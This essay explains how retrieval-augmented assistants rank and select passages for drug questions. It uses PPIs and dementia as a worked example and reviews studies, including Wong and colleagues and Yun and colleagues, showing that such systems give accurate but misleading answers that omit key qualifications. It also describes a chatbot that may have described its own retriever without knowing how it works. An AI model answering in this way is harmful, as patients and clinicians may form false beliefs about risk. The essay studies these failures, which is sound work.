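# Retrieval-augmented assistants and misleading answers about medicines

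## How an assistant that searches the literature answers a question about a medicine

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a computer program that searches a library of documents, writes an answer from the results, and cites the documents it used. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text, writes the answer. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Doctors and nurses now ask these assistants about medicines in their ordinary work. Patients do too, sometimes without realising it, because some search engines place a machine-written summary above the usual links.

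Medicines are a hard case for this method. A drug's benefit often shows within days, while some of its harms appear only after years of use or after the patient stops taking it. Different people record these facts in trial reports, official prescribing information, guidelines, and files of suspected side effects. An assistant that finds only some of these records can mislead the reader about the risk even if every sentence in its answer is true. The example followed here is the question "Is it safe to take a heartburn drug for ten years?"

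### Why developers added a search

A language model working alone answers from patterns it learned in training, and its knowledge is limited to its training text. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting weaknesses. First, guidelines and drug information change all the time, and a model does not update itself. In an evaluation the paper cites, six leading models did consistently badly on questions about newly approved drugs. Second, a doctor about to change a prescription wants to see the evidence for the advice, but early models often "hallucinated", or fluently stated invented facts, and later ones still had trouble producing accurate references.

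In principle, a search addresses both complaints. Developers can add a new guideline to the library without retraining the model, and they can restrict the library to sources they trust. The model should also invent less when it can draw on retrieved text, and readers can check the cited document. But when Kim and colleagues tested two models from 2024, they found that a standard search sometimes made the answers worse.

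### From the library to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, developers choose the documents, and software cuts each one into passages of perhaps a paragraph or two. The system searches these passages and later shows them to the model. A long trial report becomes dozens of passages, so the sentence that gives a result may end up in a different passage from the sentence that gives the length of the trial. A second, usually smaller program called an embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Its developers have trained it to produce similar vectors for texts about similar things.

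When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector as well. The retriever, the part of the system that ranks passages and selects which ones to pass to the model, compares this vector with the stored ones and keeps the closest k, a number the developers choose. This step is usually called "top-k" retrieval. Kim and colleagues set k at 16, partly to limit how many passages medical experts had to judge by hand. Sixteen passages were a tiny fraction of their library, which included PubMed (the US government's index of biomedical research), clinical guidelines, textbooks, the medical reference StatPearls and Wikipedia.

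In the last stage, software pastes the chosen passages into the prompt, the text that the language model receives, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model may also draw on what it retains from training when it writes the answer, but it does not receive the lower-ranked passages or anything else from the library.

Working systems add steps to this outline. Kim and colleagues, for instance, tried rewriting the question before the search and filtering out irrelevant passages after it. A system must still select a small set of passages, usually with a measure called cosine similarity.

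### What the similarity score measures

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it for a question q and a passage p, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the vectors' lengths removes the effect of their size, so the score depends only on the mix of subjects. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

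Real vectors have hundreds of entries, and a person can't tell what any single entry means. This example uses only three, which record how much a text concerns heartburn drugs, long duration and safety. The ten-year question has the vector (2, 2, 1), whose length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The passages and numbers are invented, but omeprazole and pantoprazole are real heartburn drugs.

| Invented passage | Origin | Vector | Score |
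|---|---|---|---|
| "Many of my readers have taken heartburn drugs for ten years and wonder if that is safe. I wouldn't worry." | Magazine column | (7, 6, 6) | 32 / (3 × 11) = 0.97 |
| "Omeprazole relieved heartburn and caused few side effects." | Two-week trial | (4, 0, 3) | 11 / (3 × 5) = 0.73 |
| "Gut infections were more common with pantoprazole than with placebo." | Three-year randomised trial | (3, 0, 4) | 10 / (3 × 5) = 0.67 |

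With k set at 2, the retriever passes the column and the two-week trial to the model. It leaves out the three-year trial, the only one of the three sources that followed patients for long. That trial's sentence about infections shares little wording with the question, and splitting the text separated it from the paragraph that gave the trial's duration. The model is left with a columnist's reassurance and a short study, and it could quote both accurately.

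If the columnist had written "I would stop at once" instead, the passage would still be about heartburn drugs, long use and safety, and its score in this toy system would still be 0.97. The formula also leaves out the number of patients in a study, its date, and whether anyone has since refuted it. *Behind the Magic*, an article in Sensible Medicine by the University of Chicago student Alex Knapp, likewise says that the score in standard retrieval measures overlap of topic and does not measure the quality of the evidence.

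OpenEvidence, the company behind a widely used assistant for American clinicians, launched a feature called EvidenceGrade in July 2026. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the feature rates medical literature with GRADE, an established scheme for judging how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. A grade beside a source helps the reader weigh what the search found, but it does not by itself make a passage appear if the search ranked it too low.

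It is harder to establish from outside whether OpenEvidence also ranks by quality. One reader of Knapp's article asked the company's chatbot and posted its reply, which described several stages of retrieval that weigh study design, source and date. The reply may well be accurate, but it is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible description of its own retriever without access to how the retriever works.

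### What the libraries contain

What a search can find depends first on what developers put into the library, and the usual kinds of source do quite different jobs.

Research abstracts are the easiest to get, and PubMed offers millions of them free. An abstract is a summary of a few hundred words at the head of a paper that gives the researchers' question and main result. The table of side effects, the number of patients who dropped out and the details of follow-up are usually in the full paper, which is often behind a paywall, so companies buy access. OpenEvidence lists the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews, among its partners in MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone*. The *New England Journal* material goes back to 1990, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered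 medical search engine*.

Panels of specialists write guidelines by reading the studies and recommending what to do for a typical patient. Guidelines are useful for deciding whether someone should start or continue a treatment. They are less useful for a rare harm that the panel did not consider or that was discovered after the panel met.

A drug's label is its official prescribing information. The manufacturer drafts it, and a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, approves it. The label lists the drug's indications, the conditions the regulator has approved it to treat, and its contraindications, the conditions in which a doctor must not give it because the likely harm outweighs the benefit. For example, reflux disease is an indication for omeprazole, and a known allergy to the drug is a contraindication. The label also gives doses, warnings and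 the side effects recorded in trials. It is the document to consult for what a regulator has accepted about a drug, but it is not meant to review all the later research.

Drug databases adapt such material for quick use at the bedside or the pharmacy counter. Pharmacists and other editors maintain entries on dosing, drug interactions, and adjustments for patients with conditions such as kidney failure.

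Reports of suspected side effects are the least processed of these sources. Patients, clinicians and manufacturers send them to regulators, who look for patterns that trials were too small or too short to reveal. Harms that take a long time to develop may show up first in these reports. But a report records only a suspicion, and the drug may not have caused the event. Nobody can work out from the reports alone how often the event happens, because people don't report the times they took the drug without a problem.

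In one major product, human editors decide what the assistant can search. UpToDate is a reference work for clinicians from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, and its assistant, UpToDate Expert AI, answers only from the publisher's own expert-written content. According to Wolters Kluwer (2025), editors and authors continuously review journals, trial data, drug labelling and research abstracts to update that content. The toy magazine column would not be included, but the assistant also cannot retrieve a study the editors left out.

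### Who uses these assistants

In a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% of American adults said they use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. The poll may well miss some exposure, since HAP's *Chatbots and Health Advice* (2026), citing earlier KFF polling, notes that people using an ordinary search engine can come across AI-written results without looking for them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in January 2026 that 40 million people a day were asking its chatbot about health. TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day* lists medications and treatment options among the regular subjects. General chatbots differ from clinical tools in what they search. They may answer from training alone or search the open web, which includes both magazine columns and trial reports.

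Clinicians use both general chatbots and products made for clinicians. Spichak (2026) writes in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that more than 80% of physicians use some AI tool in practice. Adam Rodman, a physician Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. The companies and outside researchers disagree about which kind gives better answers.

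OpenEvidence is free to licensed American clinicians, and advertising from drug and device companies pays for it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The company's statements about its reach are hard to reconcile. MedBound Times reports its claim that most practising US physicians use the product daily, while Spichak cites a company estimate that 40% of physicians use it at all. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published better numbers in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 952,008 clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, sent about 271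 million questions over that period, and notes that three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence. The number of users may climb further, since in December 2026 the company began letting any US hospital build the assistant into its electronic patient records for free, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (2026).

Figures for UpToDate Expert AI count institutions, which makes them hard to compare with OpenEvidence's. They don't measure how many doctors at those institutions use the tool. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported that about 2,500 US hospitals and health systems had adopted it by August, when the company also added guidance on drug doses. By November the number had passed 2,700, more than 95% of the American institutions that subscribe to UpToDate's enterprise edition, according to *Wolters Kluwer Acquires AgileMD for Up to $100M* (Pennic,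 2026).

Many of clinicians' questions are about treatment. In a company release carried by 01net, *Wolters Kluwer adds UpToDate Lexidrug's comprehensive drug information*, Wolters Kluwer says that 30% of the questions clinicians bring to the traditional UpToDate are about drugs. In the *JAMA* study, a third of physicians' questions to OpenEvidence were about treatment and management, while fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis. Physicians often asked about specialties other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% depending on the physician's specialty, and was highest in emergency medicine. A surgeon who asks about taking a heartburn drug for ten years has much less knowledge to check the answer against than a stomach specialist, who has a fair chance of noticing that a warning is missing.

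## What a complete answer about long-term drug effects contains

A reader has to know what a complete answer contains to notice that a warning is missing. Researchers have the same problem when they score an assistant's answer for completeness, the share of the necessary facts it includes, because somebody has to list those facts first. The list is fairly easy to write for a drug's effects in the first weeks. It is harder to write for effects after ten years, because the facts come from several kinds of study with different weaknesses, and for some drugs nobody knows them yet.

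Omeprazole and pantoprazole are heartburn drugs called proton pump inhibitors (PPIs), which block the enzyme that pumps acid into the stomach. Anyone who asks about taking them for ten years may want to know whether they raise the risk of dementia. Andrade (2026), in *Proton Pump Inhibitors and the Risk of Dementia*, counts about 20 studies of this with conflicting results, which makes a complete answer difficult.

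### What trials miss

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to take the drug or something else, often a placebo (a dummy pill). The groups then differ only by treatment and luck, so a trial is the best way to find out whether a drug causes an effect. But companies run most trials before approval to show that a drug works, and for heartburn that takes only weeks.

These trials are also small for finding harms. ICH E1, a guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators adopted in the 1990s, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that don't threaten life. It suggests giving the drug to about 1,500 people in total, 300 to 600 of them for six months and at least 100 for a year. Companies often exceed these numbers, but when they apply for approval they seldom have many patients who have taken the drug for five years.

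A trial in which nobody suffers a particular harm doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how large the risk could still be: if none of n patients had the event, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. To see why, suppose each patient has a probability p of having the event during the trial. The probability that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)^n, and the upper bound is the value of p at which this has fallen to 5%:

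(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If none of 3,000 patients followed for one year develops liver failure, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000 per year. A drug that caused liver failure in 1 of every 1,000 users each year would have a 5% chance of producing no cases in such a trial. At a rate of 1 in 3,000, the chance rises to 37%. If two million people later took the drug, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would mean 2,000 cases a year. The calculation covers only the first year. If the harm begins in the fifth, a one-year trial can't detect it, however many patients take part.

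The rule of three works for events so rare that a single case would stand out. Many old people develop dementia without taking any drug, so researchers have to detect extra cases beyond those that would occur anyway, and that takes far more patients than the rule suggests.

Trial reports tend to cover harms less fully than benefits. Researchers choose a main benefit in advance, measure it the same way in everyone and recruit enough patients to detect it. They often record harms more loosely, by asking patients how they have been, and in the abstract they may describe the drug only as "well tolerated".

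Trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, a pattern called publication bias. Erick Turner and colleagues measured it for antidepressants in 2008 by comparing the FDA's files with the journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded. The side effects seen in unpublished trials are also missing from the journals.

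### How health records can mislead

Researchers usually use observational studies, in which nobody assigns the treatment, to learn about a drug's long-term effects. They compare people who happened to take the drug with people who didn't, using insurance claims, medical records or regular check-ups. Such a study can cover millions of people for a decade. The researchers usually report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of new cases among users divided by the rate among non-users. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.44 means the rate is 44% higher among users. Its 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

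Doctors prescribe drugs to people who are ill, so comparing users with non-users partly means comparing sicker people with healthier ones. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. *Association of Proton Pump Inhibitor Use With Incident Dementia and Cognitive Decline* (Mehta, Kochar and colleagues, 2023) found clear signs of it among 18,934 older Australians and Americans in an aspirin trial. About 25% of the people using proton pump inhibitors (PPIs) took five to nine other medicines, compared with 13% of the non-users. The PPI users also had less schooling, more high blood pressure and higher depression scores. Depression and heart disease are both risk factors for dementia, and many patients with heart disease take aspirin, along with a PPI to protect the stomach.

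Researchers can adjust statistically for such differences only if their records contain them, and the choice of adjustments can reverse the result. In *Medication Exposure and Neurodegenerative Disease Risk Across National Biobanks*, PPI users at first had a higher risk of dementia. After the researchers adjusted for more than 70 diagnoses, the hazard ratios fell to 0.60 in one database and 0.70 in another, which would suggest that the drugs protect against dementia. A heartburn drug seems unlikely to prevent a third of dementia cases, so the longer list of adjustments may have introduced its own error.

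Another way to deal with confounding by indication is to compare two drugs for the same complaint. Ahn, Nolde and colleagues did this with Bavarian insurance claims in *Emulating a target trial of proton pump inhibitors and dementia risk* (2022). People who started a PPI had a hazard ratio for dementia of 1.54 compared with people who didn't. When the researchers included only people with a diagnosis for which PPIs are approved, the ratio was 1.32. When they compared PPI starters with people starting an H2 blocker, an older kind of acid-reducing drug, it was 0.93 (0.85–1.01), showing no increase in risk.

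The data from Ahn and colleagues can't show which of two explanations is right. The more obvious one is that people with stomach trouble have a higher risk of dementia whichever drug they take. The other is that both kinds of drug are harmful, in which case comparing them would hide the harm. Ahn and colleagues question the first explanation because several studies have also linked H2 blockers to dementia.

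Dementia also develops slowly, often for years before a doctor diagnoses it. A person in the early stages may eat badly, feel unwell and see a doctor more often, and may be prescribed a stomach drug as a result. The prescription then comes before the diagnosis but after the disease began. In the Bavarian data, 25% of the dementia diagnoses among people who started a PPI came in the first year, too soon for the drug to be a likely cause, compared with 14% among the others. Leaving out that year lowered the hazard ratio from 1.71 to 1.54. A Catalan study, *Proton pump inhibitors and the risk of Alzheimer's disease and non-Alzheimer's dementias*, required five years between the first prescription and the diagnosis. It found no clear link with Alzheimer's disease (odds ratio 1.06, 0.93–1.21) and a weak one with other dementias (1.20, 1.05–1.37). Early symptoms probably explain part of the association,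 but perhaps not all of it.

People who stay on a drug for years also differ from people who stop. Patients who feel ill on a drug tend to give it up, so the long-term users are those who tolerate it best. People who take their medicines faithfully may look after themselves better in other ways too. Both effects make a drug look safer than it is. PPIs could instead look more harmful than they are, because the patients who stay on them may be those whose obesity, heart disease or depression also persists.

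The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers define use. Andrade describes a later Bavarian study of several million people in which researchers analysed the same records in two ways. The hazard ratio for dementia was 1.04 when they classified people by whether they had started a PPI, and 1.85 when they tracked who was taking the drug over time. Andrade considers the higher figure more trustworthy in principle because it reflects actual use, but warns that long-term users may also have had other risk factors for longer.

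### What reports of suspected side effects can show

Reports of suspected side effects are most useful when an event is rare, striking and occurs soon after the first dose. If several young people develop liver failure within weeks of starting a new drug, a regulator may notice the pattern before researchers find it in a study. Reports are less useful for detecting a link between a drug and dementia in an 80-year-old who has taken it for eight years for a stomach problem, because the family and the doctor have little reason to suspect the drug.

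Because the reports can't give a rate, analysts divide the share of a drug's reports that mention a given event by the same share for other drugs. *A pharmacovigilance study of association between proton pump inhibitor and dementia event* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) found 2,396 cases of dementia in people taking PPIs in the FDA's reports from 2004 to 2020. The ratio was 0.98 (0.94–1.02), so dementia made up about the same share of reports for PPIs as for other drugs.

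A reporting ratio near 1 is weak evidence that a drug doesn't cause a slow, common harm. Suppose 100 of a drug's 10,000 reports mention dementia, and a lawsuit about kidney damage then prompts 10,000 more reports that don't mention it. The share for dementia halves, although nothing about dementia has changed. A high ratio can still give researchers a reason to investigate.

### Two studies of heartburn drugs and dementia

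Much of the worry about PPIs and dementia goes back to a German study that Gomm and colleagues published in 2016. They used claims data, the records of prescriptions and diagnoses that an insurer keeps to pay for care. According to Modest (2016), in *Primary Care Corner with Geoffrey Modest MD*, they counted people as regular users if they had a PPI prescription in every quarter of an 18-month period.

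Randomised evidence is much scarcer. *Proton Pump Inhibitor Use and Risk of Dementia* (Abu-Mallouh, Al-Naamani and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 systematic reviews, which drew on 21 studies, only one of them a randomised trial. Moayyedi, Eikelboom and colleagues ran the largest placebo-controlled trial of a PPI, COMPASS, alongside a test of blood thinners, and reported it in *Safety of Proton Pump Inhibitors Based on a Large, Multi-Year, Randomized Trial* (2019). COMPASS is the real source of the finding about gut infections in the toy search for the ten-year question.

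| | German claims study (2016) | Pantoprazole trial (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73,679 insured people aged 75 or over | 17,598 people with heart or artery disease, in 33 countries |
| Average age | 83 to 84 | 68 |
| Comparison | 2,950 regular PPI users and 70,729 non-users | 8,791 people on 40 mg of pantoprazole a day and 8,807 on placebo |
| Time covered | Records from 2004 to 2011 | Median of three years, five at most for nearly everyone |
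| Source of dementia cases | Diagnosis codes in the claims | Interviews every six months |
| Dementia cases | 29,510 in total | 55 on pantoprazole, 46 on placebo |
| Result (95% interval) | Hazard ratio 1.44 (1.36–1.52) | Odds ratio 1.20 (0.81–1.78) |

Dementia was uncommon enough in the trial that the odds ratio approximates a ratio of risks. The trial's confidence interval, 0.81 to 1.78, includes the German estimate of 1.44, so the two results are compatible even though only the German one appears to show harm. If pantoprazole raised the risk by 44%, we would expect about 66 cases on the drug, given the 46 on placebo. There were 55, roughly halfway between no effect and the German estimate.

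Moayyedi and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial could reliably detect only an odds ratio of about 2.06 or more for dementia. They correctly point out that their estimate of 1.20 lies below the whole German interval, but this comparison leaves out the uncertainty in their own estimate.

The German study's confidence interval is narrow because the study was large, but a large sample does not remove confounding. Modest notes that smoking, alcohol and obesity may have been more common among PPI users, and that the adjustments may have missed particular drugs that affect thinking. Occasional users had a smaller increase in risk, with a hazard ratio of 1.16, which would be expected if the drug did harm, but also if sicker people took more of it. Modest finds a causal link biologically plausible because PPIs raised levels of the Alzheimer's protein beta-amyloid in mice and can reduce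 the absorption of vitamin B12. Andrade calls the proposed mechanisms speculative.

The trial avoids confounding by indication, but it has other limits. The comparison excluded patients whose doctors thought they needed a PPI, so the people most likely to take one for ten years were largely absent. About a fifth of the participants in each group permanently stopped taking their tablets, which tends to shrink any difference between the groups. No independent panel checked the dementia diagnoses, and a person with early dementia may not report it well at an interview. *Do proton pump inhibitors increase mortality?* adds that the trial could have missed harms that develop slowly, and raises the funding as a possible conflict of interest. Bayer sponsored the work, although a university-affiliated institute analysed the data independently.

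An assistant could write a fluent answer from either study. The review *Deprescribing* gives the German hazard ratio for PPIs and lists the factors Gomm and colleagues adjusted for. An assistant that retrieved this passage could correctly report a 44% higher risk of dementia "even after adjustment". A man who takes aspirin and has had a bleeding ulcer might read this and stop the PPI that protects his stomach. He wouldn't learn that the study can't show that PPIs cause dementia, or that a randomised trial found no clear increase.

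If the assistant retrieved McMaster University's *Global study finds acid reflux drug safe for long-term use* (2019), it could quote the statement that the drug is safe "even long term". The same announcement says the study lasted three years. That is long for a drug trial, but a woman of 80 who expects to take the drug until she is 90 would be reassured by a study that followed mostly younger people for only three years. An answer that cited both studies would be better, though it would still be out of date.

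### What later studies changed

The dementia diagnoses in Mehta and colleagues' study were much better than those in the German study or the trial, because participants took repeated memory and thinking tests and a panel of specialists reviewed suspected cases. Over a median of 4.5 years, 572 people developed dementia, and PPI users had a hazard ratio of 0.88 (0.72–1.08). The American College of Gastroenterology (2023) reports that longer follow-up, to a median of 6.3 years, gave a similar hazard ratio of 0.91 (0.78–1.07). But the participants were healthy volunteers when they joined, and the researchers didn't know how long the PPI users had already been taking the drugs.

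Another American study did look at how long people had taken proton pump inhibitors (PPIs). According to the American Academy of Neurology's *Long-Term Use of Certain Acid Reflux Drugs Linked to Higher Risk* (2023), researchers followed 5,712 people with an average age of 75. Those who had taken PPIs for more than 4.4 years had 24 cases of dementia per 1,000 people per year, compared with 19 among those who had never taken them. After adjustment, the long-term users' risk was 33% higher. The study found no increase with shorter use. Only 58 of the cases were in the long-term group, and the researchers couldn't count PPIs bought without a prescription.

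This result matters most for someone planning ten years of treatment, but it could reflect differences between people who stay on a drug and people who stop. Mehta and colleagues also looked for a link with sustained use, and the longer follow-up gave a hazard ratio of 0.96 (0.91–1.00). The two studies are hard to reconcile.

Combining all the studies doesn't resolve the conflict. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistency in the Association Between Proton Pump Inhibitor Use and Dementia Risk*, pooled 18 studies with 6.3 million people and got a risk ratio of 1.14 (0.98–1.33). The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain. The pooled result also depended on one large Welsh study, *Proton pump inhibitors and dementia risk* by Cooksey, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in which PPI users had less dementia than non-users. Without that study, the ratio was 1.17 (1.03–1.34),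 which is barely statistically significant. Peng and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low using GRADE. Andrade doubts that they should have pooled such different study designs and objects to their treating dementia as a rare event in old people.

The combined evidence makes it unlikely that PPIs double the risk of dementia within about three years. Long use may increase the risk by a smaller amount, or not at all. Andrade advises treating PPI use as a marker of future dementia risk without assuming it is a cause. Long-term use is also linked to other harms, so Andrade and Peng et al. both recommend keeping treatment as short as the patient's condition allows.

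### A checklist for a complete answer

An answer about a drug's long-term effects should cover seven things. The notes apply them to the heartburn question.

1. Population: whom the researchers studied, and how closely they resemble the person asking. The trial enrolled people with heart or artery disease and the German study people over 75. A healthy 45-year-old with reflux resembles neither group.

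2. Dose and duration: how much people took and for how long. The trial tested 40 mg of pantoprazole a day for about three years, so an answer about ten years has to say that it goes beyond the trial.

3. Comparator: what the researchers compared the drug with. Someone choosing between a PPI and an H2 blocker should hear about the Bavarian comparison of those two drugs, which showed no difference in dementia. The ratio of 1.54 compares a PPI with no PPI, which is a different choice.

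4. Absolute risk: how many people out of a stated number have the event in a stated time. In the trial, about 6 in 1,000 people on pantoprazole and 5 in 1,000 on placebo reported dementia over three years, a gap that chance could easily explain. For gut infections the trial found one extra case for every 301 people treated, though the interval ran from 152 to 9,190.

5. Certainty of the evidence: how far the studies can be trusted, and whether they agree. Here the certainty is very low, and an answer should report the conflict instead of picking a side.

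6. Who should not take the drug: the contraindications and important interactions, which a paper about dementia has little reason to list. Besides allergy, omeprazole's label lists treatment with the HIV medicine rilpivirine as a contraindication. Andrade advises pantoprazole for patients on clopidogrel, an anti-clotting drug, because omeprazole can interfere with its activation. The answer should also cover stopping, since the American Academy of Neurology warns that symptoms may get worse if a patient stops a PPI abruptly.

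7. What has not been studied: the gaps that bear on the question. COMPASS did not follow people for ten years, and Ahn and colleagues consider a randomised trial of PPIs and dementia infeasible because the disease takes so long to develop. If an answer leaves this out, the reader can't tell whether researchers looked for a harm and found none or never looked.

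## How an accurate answer can mislead

An assistant can leave out most of that checklist without writing a false sentence. Suppose it answers the ten-year question with "A large randomised trial found no clear increase in dementia among people taking pantoprazole." That is true, but a woman planning ten years of treatment will probably conclude that researchers have checked the drug over a similar period, although the trial lasted about three years.

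An answer is accurate but misleading if every sentence in it is true and agrees with its source, yet a sensible reader would form a false belief about something that matters to their decision. The belief may be about the drug or about how much researchers know. The table compares this fault with more familiar ones, using made-up answers about PPIs.

| Fault | Made-up answer | What would expose it |
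|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "A 2022 trial followed 30,000 people on omeprazole for ten years." | Looking for the trial, which doesn't exist |
| Error | "Dementia developed in 44% of regular PPI users." | Reading the German claims study, where the rate was 44% higher among users |
| Outdated fact | "No randomised trial has reported on PPIs and dementia." | Checking the date, since the pantoprazole trial reported in 2019 |
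| Misleading though accurate | "A large randomised trial found no clear increase in dementia among people taking pantoprazole." | Knowing that the trial lasted about three years |

Someone who checks the pantoprazole sentence against the trial report will find that the two agree.

### What readers infer from silence

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how people communicate more than their words state. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them, so they expect the speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the purpose requires. In one of Grice's examples, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a job teaching philosophy. The letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance. Its reader reasons that the professor knows the student's work and what the job requires, and would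 have mentioned a talent for philosophy if there were one. The reader concludes that the student is a poor philosopher, even though everything in the letter may be true. Grice called a conclusion of this kind an implicature.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting anything already said, often by adding a few words. If the assistant adds "but the trial lasted only three years", the first part of its answer stays true and the reader no longer draws the wrong conclusion.

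The inference also depends on what the speaker knows. If the professor had never taught the student, the reader could infer nothing from the letter's omission of philosophy. When a pharmacist hands over a medicine and mentions no interactions, the customer can reasonably assume that the pharmacist has considered them. But an assistant may omit an interaction because the relevant passage ranked seventeenth and the system kept only sixteen, and the patient can't tell that omission from a considered one. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of completeness in medical chatbots, makes the same point about an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but omits a dangerous interaction. The patient gets no sign that anything is missing, so they have no reason to look elsewhere.

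### The argument of Wong and colleagues

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, apply Grice's idea to assistants that search. They wrote it as a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, so it argues for a view and supports it with a study of real searches. They don't number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

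1. Readers expect an answer to include whatever matters to their decision.
2. The system looks for text that fits the literal question.
3. Sources often put their qualifications in text that doesn't fit the literal question, so the answer leaves them out.
4. Readers therefore come to believe something that the full source would not support.

The researchers ran 178 queries through Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's ordinary results, and through Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose with citations.

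Thirty-nine of the queries concerned 13 disputed diagnoses, such as adrenal fatigue and wind turbine syndrome. The researchers searched for each one by name and then asked for its symptoms in two wordings, both of which presuppose that the condition exists. The other 139 concerned 28 procedures, from mammograms to lung transplants, and asked why the procedure is safe, why it is dangerous, or what its complications are. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then checked each answer for faults such as failing to mention that a diagnosis is disputed. The researchers spot-checked its labels and settled the doubtful ones.

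| Measure | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Says the diagnosis is disputed, when searched by name | 100% | 100% |
| Says the diagnosis is disputed, when asked for symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Overlap between the sources for "safe" and "dangerous" | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Says how common complications are, when asked for complications | 4% | 5% |
| Mentions the procedure's benefits, when asked for complications | 6% | 10% |

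The overlap score, called Jaccard similarity, is the number of pages that both answers cite divided by the number of different pages cited in either. If two answers cite eight pages each and share two, they cite 14 different pages in total, so the score is 2/14, or 0.14.

### How well the argument holds up

The results for disputed diagnoses are the best evidence that these systems answer the literal question. Both services mentioned the dispute every time someone searched for the condition by name, so the information was clearly available. When someone asked for symptoms instead, many answers left the dispute out. More than half still included it, so literal matching is only a tendency.

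The overlap scores are harder to interpret, because a question about dangers ought to bring up pages about dangers. Wong and colleagues also don't report how much the sources overlap when someone asks the same question twice, so it is hard to say how low an overlap of 0.16 is.

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, did include such a baseline. They call the earlier analysis of wording preliminary, and they removed the search from their experiment. Eight language models answered pairs of questions such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" Both versions came with the same trial abstracts, so the retriever could not cause any difference between the answers. Another model judged whether the two answers reported the same direction of evidence.

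When the researchers asked a positively worded question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When they asked the positive and the negative version, agreement fell to 72.0%. The gap was wider (78.4% against 70.7%) in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view over four turns. So wording affects how a model reads evidence as well as what a search finds. The effect in single questions is small, however, and it is perhaps more worrying that the same question, asked twice, got answers in different directions about a quarter of the time.

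Wong and colleagues give examples of answers that omitted important qualifications from their sources. Two answers about double mastectomy, the removal of both breasts, cited the same Medical News Today page. The answer to "why dangerous" listed infection, bleeding and blood clots, while the answer to "why safe" described how much the operation lowers the risk of cancer in women with certain genetic mutations. Both were accurate, but a woman reading the page itself would have seen both the risks and the benefit. Another answer correctly stated that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return, but left out the source's statement that for most patients it prevents no more cancer than less invasive surgery does. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so the examples don't show how common it is.

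The evidence is weakest on how readers interpret these answers. Wong and colleagues did not ask any patients what they took an answer to mean, but they cite Gershman and Ullman's finding that people often read a cause into a statement about a correlation. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, point to evidence that people rarely check Google's summaries against the sources and trust an answer more when it has citations. Many readers therefore probably take a short answer as complete, though some surely treat it as a place to start. Evidence of harm is also hard to collect. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health advice hurts someone, no record of it exists outside the company's platform, and users have no channel for reporting it.

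### Antibiotics and colon cancer

In one example, Wong and colleagues searched for "do antibiotics cause colon cancer" and got an answer that began "yes, taking antibiotics can slightly increase the risk of developing colon cancer".

The studies behind the answer found colon cancer somewhat more often in people who had taken antibiotics. As with PPIs and dementia, early symptoms or other differences between users and non-users could explain the link. The answer didn't mention that, according to Wong and colleagues, scientists currently have no evidence that antibiotics cause the disease.

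The user asked about a cause, so "yes" confirms one. The user expects a cooperative source to mention any serious doubt, so when the answer mentions none, they treat the matter as settled. "Slightly" doesn't help much, because without an absolute risk the user can't tell whether it means one extra case in 100 people or one in 100,000. Someone halfway through treatment for a kidney infection might stop early as a result.

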